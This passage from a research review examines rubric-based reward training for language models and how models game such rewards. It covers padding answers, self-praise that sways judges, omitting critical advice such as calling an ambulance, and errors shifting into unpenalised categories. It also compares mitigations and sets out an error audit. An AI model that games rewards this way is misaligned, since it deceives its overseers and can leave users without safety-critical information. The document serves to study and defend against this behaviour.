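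Their remedy limits how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers, and it ranked answers more accurately than the methods they compared it with. But they count a ranking as correct when it puts answers that meet more criteria first. By that standard, Answer B is better than Answer A, so we can't tell from their results whether a sum hides a critical omission.

### Science, dialogue and writing

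If the weighted sum alone were enough to cause the damage, the damage should be similar in every domain. To check this, the researchers scored models from four domains on the same four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. They also repeated the edit tests in each domain.

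| Domain | Score before training | Change with plain sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Writing improved under the same plain sum, even though its reward favoured extra material almost as strongly as the medical one did. The researchers don't establish why, but suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end. So a weighted sum doesn't by itself make answers worse. The effect also depends on what the criteria reward and what the task requires.

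In science, changing the sum alone explains much less of the improvement than in medicine. Grouping the original criteria, giving one overall score, and rewriting each criterion separately each recovered at most 3.2 points, while the full ProRubric method recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require a specific derivation, which a model can't satisfy by naming something, and in 195 of 300 cases naming an item left the reward unchanged. The science rubrics also averaged only 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

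It isn't clear that the science answers got worse. In the comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained science model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained one. According to the paper, the judges disagree about whether completeness is worth the extra length. Of the trained answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed when it checked them for unnecessary material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. So the same judge reported a decline when it checked the four general criteria one at a time and an improvement when it compared whole answers.

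Grouping can do worse than a plain sum when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific literature, the 4B model trained with ProRubric scored 61.1 and the plain-sum model scored 62.9. The ProRubric model's answers sometimes left out niche methods that the other model listed.

### Credit that depends on other criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also change how the reward combines criteria, but they link individual criteria instead of forming groups. For example, an answer should earn little for giving the right dose of the wrong drug. Before training, a language model marks which criteria are prerequisites for others. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

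$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if a prerequisite is unmet. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the other. If the dose scores 0.9 and the choice of drug, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.1, the dose earns 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

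Two models were trained with three rewards, and the scores were averaged over medical, writing and legal questions. Another version kept the plain sum but included the prerequisites in the criteria.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite is unmet | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Reduced credit if a prerequisite is unmet | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Plain sum, prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |

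Rewriting the criteria achieved a little over half of the improvement, so both the rubric's content and the way its criteria were combined mattered here too. Random links between criteria lowered the medical score slightly, so the links also had to be meaningful. Withholding all credit did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this to judging errors, because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite can remove credit that the answer deserved. ProRubric may avoid some of these errors by using one verdict for the whole group.

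These scores come from rubrics and compare trained models only with one another, so they can't show an error shift. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make up for a criterion that the rubric omits. The method also might not change the chest-pain example, because advice to rest doesn't depend on advice to call an ambulance, and Answer B would keep its points for advising rest.

A stricter rule would deal with that case. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label some criteria as essential and give an answer no reward if it fails one of these or only partly meets two. If calling an ambulance were essential, Answer B would score 0. Their full method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with training on answers that a program can check, but it also checked the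 criteria more reliably, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rule.

Strict rules can also leave a model with little to learn from. If every sampled answer to a question fails an essential criterion and scores 0, GRPO makes none of them more likely. The single-group version of ProRubric had a similar problem because about two-thirds of its sets of sampled answers received identical rewards.

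## Changing the criteria during training, and checking whether errors moved

Grouping criteria changes how the points add up, but the list of criteria is still fixed before training. If the model develops a fault that no criterion covers, the reward doesn't penalize it for the rest of the run. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to prevent this by adding criteria, testing them in advance, or hiding some of them.

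### New criteria from the model's own answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a rubric that awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary remark about acid. Both get full marks. Such remarks are hard to list in advance, but the difference is easy to notice when the two answers are side by side.

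Their method makes this comparison at every training step. For each question, it pairs eight answers from the current model with eight from a control model, which is either the original model or the model from the previous step. Another language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones for that step.

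The choice of control model should matter most when a fault has become common. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers had the fault and 95% of the current model's do. Nearly all answers from the current model and the previous step's model will have the fault, so a pair with one answer from each will differ on it less than 10% of the time, while a current answer and an original one will differ 86% of the time.

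Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria, the difference between the ideal training update $g_U$ and the actual one $g_R$ has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le C\sum_{k\ \text{missing}}|w_k|$$

Here $C$ depends on how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But the result assumes that every listed criterion belongs on the list and has the right weight, so adding a criterion that readers don't care about would introduce another error.

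The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. They scored the trained model on human-written rubrics without the added criteria, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare, without a rubric, the trained model's answers with the original model's. They also used AlpacaEval, which can adjust its win rates for answer length.

| Training | Score on human-written rubrics | Wins without a rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
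|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed general criteria added | 59.4 | 59.1% | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| New criteria, original model as control | 62.7 | 67.6% | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria, previous step as control | 63.2 | 68.2% | 55.0% | 30.4% |

(The first win rate is below 50% probably because a win counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders.)

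The comparison without a rubric can reflect faults that are on neither list, so this test measures more than agreement about the listed criteria. However, the last two columns show that most of the apparent improvement went along with longer answers. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but the length-adjusted rate didn't rise. With the new criteria, a gain of 24 or 25 points shrank to 2 or 3 after adjusting for length. Fixed general criteria then did almost as well as one of the two online versions.

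The new criteria may encourage longer answers. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, the method added 13 criteria with a total weight of 43. One, worth 3 points, rewards a concise answer. Most of the others reward additional material, such as an economic analysis, a purification strategy and advice on larger-scale production. This resembles the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in RubricHub. Rezaei and colleagues don't report how often each type of error occurred, so padding could have increased while overall preference improved.

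*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing criteria to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. Before training, a language model writes permanent criteria for each question from retrieved documents. During training, it reads a group of the trained model's answers and search results, then proposes one to five more criteria. These can reward new relevant knowledge or penalize faults, such as copying a source word for word to make a citation look precise.

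The program saves effort by keeping only the added criteria on which the sampled answers differ most. It drops any criterion that all the answers meet or all fail, since such a criterion can't affect which answer in the group scores higher. But this means that if a fault spreads to every answer in a group, the program drops the criterion against it. Criteria against rare faults are also more likely to be dropped, because their scores vary less. If 8 of 16 answers fail a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.50, and if only one fails, it is 0.24. The program could therefore drop a criterion against a harmful claim in one answer and keep one against a minor fault in eight.

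Shao and colleagues tested whether changing the criteria during training could correct an unexpected fault. They trained repeatedly on a single request for a survey of retrieval research, starting with a rubric whose only criterion was to mention the first paper on the method. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. When the criteria could change, the rubric gained a penalty for such code, and fewer answers contained it than in a run with the original rubric. This is direct evidence about an unlisted error, but it comes from one question and one fault. Qwen models were already known to write code unprompted, so the code may have reflected an existing tendency rather than an error that training introduced.

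Their tests of unchanging rubrics provide a broader comparison. Each run below lasted 500 steps and used only scientific questions.

| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Rubrics written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
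| Rubrics written after searching | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three kinds of rubric raised the score on ScholarQA-CS2, which also grades citations, and lowered the scores on ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench. Searching before writing the rubrics prevented almost all the losses outside ResearchQA. The mix of gains and losses looks like an error shift, but the benchmarks contain different questions, so the model may instead have become more specialized in one kind of question.

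Adding the changing criteria improved the average score by up to 2 points over permanent ones alone. That average leaves out ResearchQA, where the unchanging rubrics had caused the largest losses. In the full training run, the ResearchQA score rose from 68.5 to 75.7 and the other three scores rose too, but that run also lasted longer and included more varied questions. All four benchmarks use their own rubrics, so they can reveal errors that the training rubric omits, but not errors that both rubrics omit.

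### Criteria against known and simulated tricks

Developers can write a criterion against a trick they have already seen. Rezaei and colleagues describe an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which answers began to include self-praise. This is a judging error rather than a gap in the rubric, because a sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" could lead the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

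*AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models to follow complex instructions, using generated rubrics and a judge trained to apply them. According to *Rubric Dropout*, it also adds a fixed set of penalties for known faults to the rubrics. *AdvancedIF* reports that the full method makes models much better at following instructions. Since the rubrics reward this ability directly, the result doesn't show whether other kinds of errors became more common. The fixed penalties also can't cover a trick that first appears during training.

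Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such tricks before training. Each round of their method works as follows:

1. One language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious fault.
2. The judge checks whether the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric.
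4. The judge checks that the faulty answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, while the revised one catches the wrong continent.

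Across nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. This improvement didn't require much longer rubrics. On one group of tests, the average length rose from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

Yang and colleagues then trained three models on 2,000 real user requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.7% to 39.6%, and the length-adjusted rate from 28.9% to 33.6%. The best competing method had a slightly higher ordinary rate (40.0%) but a lower adjusted one (31.9%). Adjusting for length again removes much of the gain, though more of it remains than in the experiment by Rezaei and colleagues. The judge compared whole answers, so unlisted faults could count against the model. Yang and colleagues reasonably call the result indirect evidence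 that their method reduces reward hacking, since win rates don't show which errors changed.

Their search considers only faulty answers that get full marks, but a model in training gets most of its reward from partly successful answers. For example, it could fail a criterion about an emergency and meet three easy ones instead. Such an answer would not trigger a revision, because it already loses points. The method may therefore be better at finding missing criteria than at finding bad trade-offs among existing ones.

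### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the written list of criteria but hides a random part of it at each training step, to make shortcuts less reliable. It scores all answers to the same prompt against the same reduced rubric, which always has at least three criteria. For example, an opening summary that satisfies "well organized" earns nothing from that criterion when it is hidden.

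Suppose an answer is 4 points ahead of its group's average, and the program hides each criterion with a probability of one half. On average, the answer keeps a lead of 2 points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the remaining lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the standard deviation is 1. Hiding criteria therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that lead on one criterion than for answers that lead by the same total across several.

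The noise also affects legitimate criteria. In the chest-pain example, hiding half the time the criterion that rewards advice to call an ambulance gives the model a less reliable reason to include that advice. *Rubric Dropout* mentions protecting essential criteria from being hidden but doesn't test this. Hiding criteria also can't add a penalty for a fault that the full rubric omits.

The paper's two main measures of reward hacking compare the training judge with a stronger judge on the same criteria. They are the gap between the judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. Both could improve while a fault the criteria don't cover became more common. The stronger judge's own score is somewhat more informative, because the test rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400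 to 600.

| Share hidden | Stronger judge, medicine | Gap between judges, medicine | Stronger judge, science | Gap between judges, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

The improvement comes from a slower decline. With the full rubric, the science score peaked at 67.5, above the late average of 57.4 with half the criteria hidden. A developer who stopped at the peak would do better than one who trained to the end with this method. But finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

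The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the late score was 23.2 with the full rubric and 26.2 with half of it hidden, but a second run with half hidden scored only 23.1. The science gains at the larger size are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

Hiding half of a rubric's criteria at random works less well when the rubric contains near-duplicates, as rubrics often do. If three criteria cover the same thing, all three will be hidden only about one time in eight. A variant that hides similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher on the test rubrics. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the sampled answers differ most gave a medical score of 27.0, which was 1.2 points below the result without any change. A difference this small from one run is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test DR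 Tulu's rule for deciding which added criteria to keep separately, since that rule is similar.

*Rubric Dropout* also breaks the scores down by type of criterion. After 600 steps of medical training, the 8-billion-parameter model met 31.3% of criteria about the user's context when trained with the full rubric and 44.0% when trained with half of it hidden. For communication criteria, the figures were 35.4% and 35.9%. This breakdown is more informative than an overall score, but it compares two trained models, so it can't show whether training shifted errors.

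### New penalties can move errors again

A new penalty changes the incentives for everything it applies to. Suppose developers respond to padding by deducting 1 point per 100 characters from a score out of 100. A 200-character warning about a drug interaction now incurs a 2-point deduction. If the rubric awards 1 point for the warning, omitting it raises the score by 1 point. If no criterion mentions the warning, omitting it raises the score by 2 points, whereas before the change it made no difference. The penalty discourages padding, but it also discourages useful text that earns fewer points than its length loses.

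Penalizing length only above a limit would protect the warning if a full answer fits within that limit. The limit has to vary by question, because explaining a treatment takes more space than naming a capital city. Adjusting for length only in an evaluation, as AlpacaEval does, doesn't pressure the model to cut the warning unless developers use the adjusted score to choose what to train.

The penalty for copied text in *DR Tulu* could have a similar side effect. A model that stops copying has to paraphrase, which can introduce errors. Checking only for copied text would miss these errors, so the penalty would look completely successful.

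Yang and colleagues have some evidence that carelessly added criteria do harm. In one version of their method, a language model described possible faults without any check that an actual answer had them. Average accuracy across the nine test sets still rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, but on one set of difficult chat questions it fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. They suggest that criteria based on unconfirmed faults can penalize valid answers. With the full checks, accuracy on that set rose to 78.7%.

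### An audit of errors before and after training

Anyone who adds a penalty can use the procedure below to check what else it changed. The procedure combines the useful parts of these tests with a comparison against the original model, which the tests often lack.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose questions that were not in the training data, and collect answers from the model before and after training with the same instructions and length limit. Mix the answers so that annotators can't tell which model wrote them.
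2. **Count every error type.** Include the types that the reward penalizes, the types it weights lightly and those it ignores. Omissions need a list of the facts each answer should contain, and abstentions need their own category.
3. **Keep some types out of the reward.** As with the removed rewards in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, training then has no direct incentive to inflate the scores for these types.
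4. **Let annotators report other faults.** If they notice a new kind, add it to the list and check all the answers again, including those from before training. Otherwise the fault will seem to have appeared only when someone started looking for it.
5. **Compare whole answers without a rubric.** Show each pair in both orders, and report the result with and without an adjustment for length.
6. **Report several rates.** Give false claims per answer and per claim, and omissions per answer and per required fact.

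To see why the choice of rate matters, suppose each model answers the same 100 questions, every question has 8 facts that a reader needs, and training halves the length of the answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 200 | 100 |
| False claims per answer | 2 | 1 |
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 10% |
| True claims | 1,800 | 900 |
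| Required facts left out | 100 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Omissions per answer | 1 | 2 |

False claims per answer have halved, but the share of claims that are false has not changed. That share would have fallen if the model had mainly removed doubtful claims. Omissions have doubled, so errors have shifted between categories if the reward penalized false claims and gave omissions little or no weight.

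The total penalty can hide or reveal the problem, depending on the weights. If a false claim adds 5 points and an omission adds none, the penalty for the same 200 answers falls from 1,000 to 500 after training. If an omission adds 1 point, the penalty falls from 1,100 to 700. If an omission also adds 5 points, the penalty is 1,500 both before and after training.

The shorter answers may still suit some readers. Of the 900 true claims that disappeared, only 100 were required facts, and much of the rest may have been padding. If readers comparing the answers without a rubric prefer the new ones even though they leave out more, the list of required facts may be too long, but if they prefer the old ones, the omissions probably matter.

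### Costs and blind spots

Fact-checking will probably be one of the largest expenses. At the earlier estimate of $4 per long answer, checking 200 answers costs about $800, or $1,600 with two annotators per answer. Experts would also have to write the lists of required facts, and medical or legal questions would cost more. The comparison without a rubric is much cheaper if a language model does it, because comparing 100 pairs in both orders takes only 200 judgments.

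Automatic judges could reduce the other costs too, but their verdicts need to be checked against people's. Rezaei and colleagues collected human verdicts on two to six answers for each of 1,000 prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the automatic judges they tested averaged 0.81 on general questions and 0.77 on expert ones. In an audit, people could judge a random sample and automatic judges the rest, and the human sample could be used to estimate the automatic judges' error in each category. That estimate should cover answers from both models, since a judge may be less accurate on the new style of answer.

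One hundred questions are enough to detect a large shift but not a small one. If errors occur independently and at random, the rise from 1 to 2 omissions per answer in the example is almost six times its standard error. A rise from 1 to 1.2 would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. Detecting rare faults requires far larger samples, because a fault that occurs in 3% of answers has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

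The audit can also miss faults that its questions don't bring out. A model might answer single questions well but contradict itself in a long conversation. Annotators without the right expertise may overlook a plausible medical error, even if they are allowed to report any fault they notice. Comparing only the first and last models would miss an error that rose and fell during training, though this matters only if someone might use a version from the middle of the run.

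To test whether a particular penalty caused a shift, developers would have to train again without it, preferably more than once. Two runs of *Rubric Dropout* with the same settings differed by 3 points, so a single repetition can mislead. Developers also need to reserve some questions and error types for a final check. If they use the same audit to choose among many trained models, they will tend to select models that happen to do well on it, and the error types kept out of the reward will gradually stop being an independent test.
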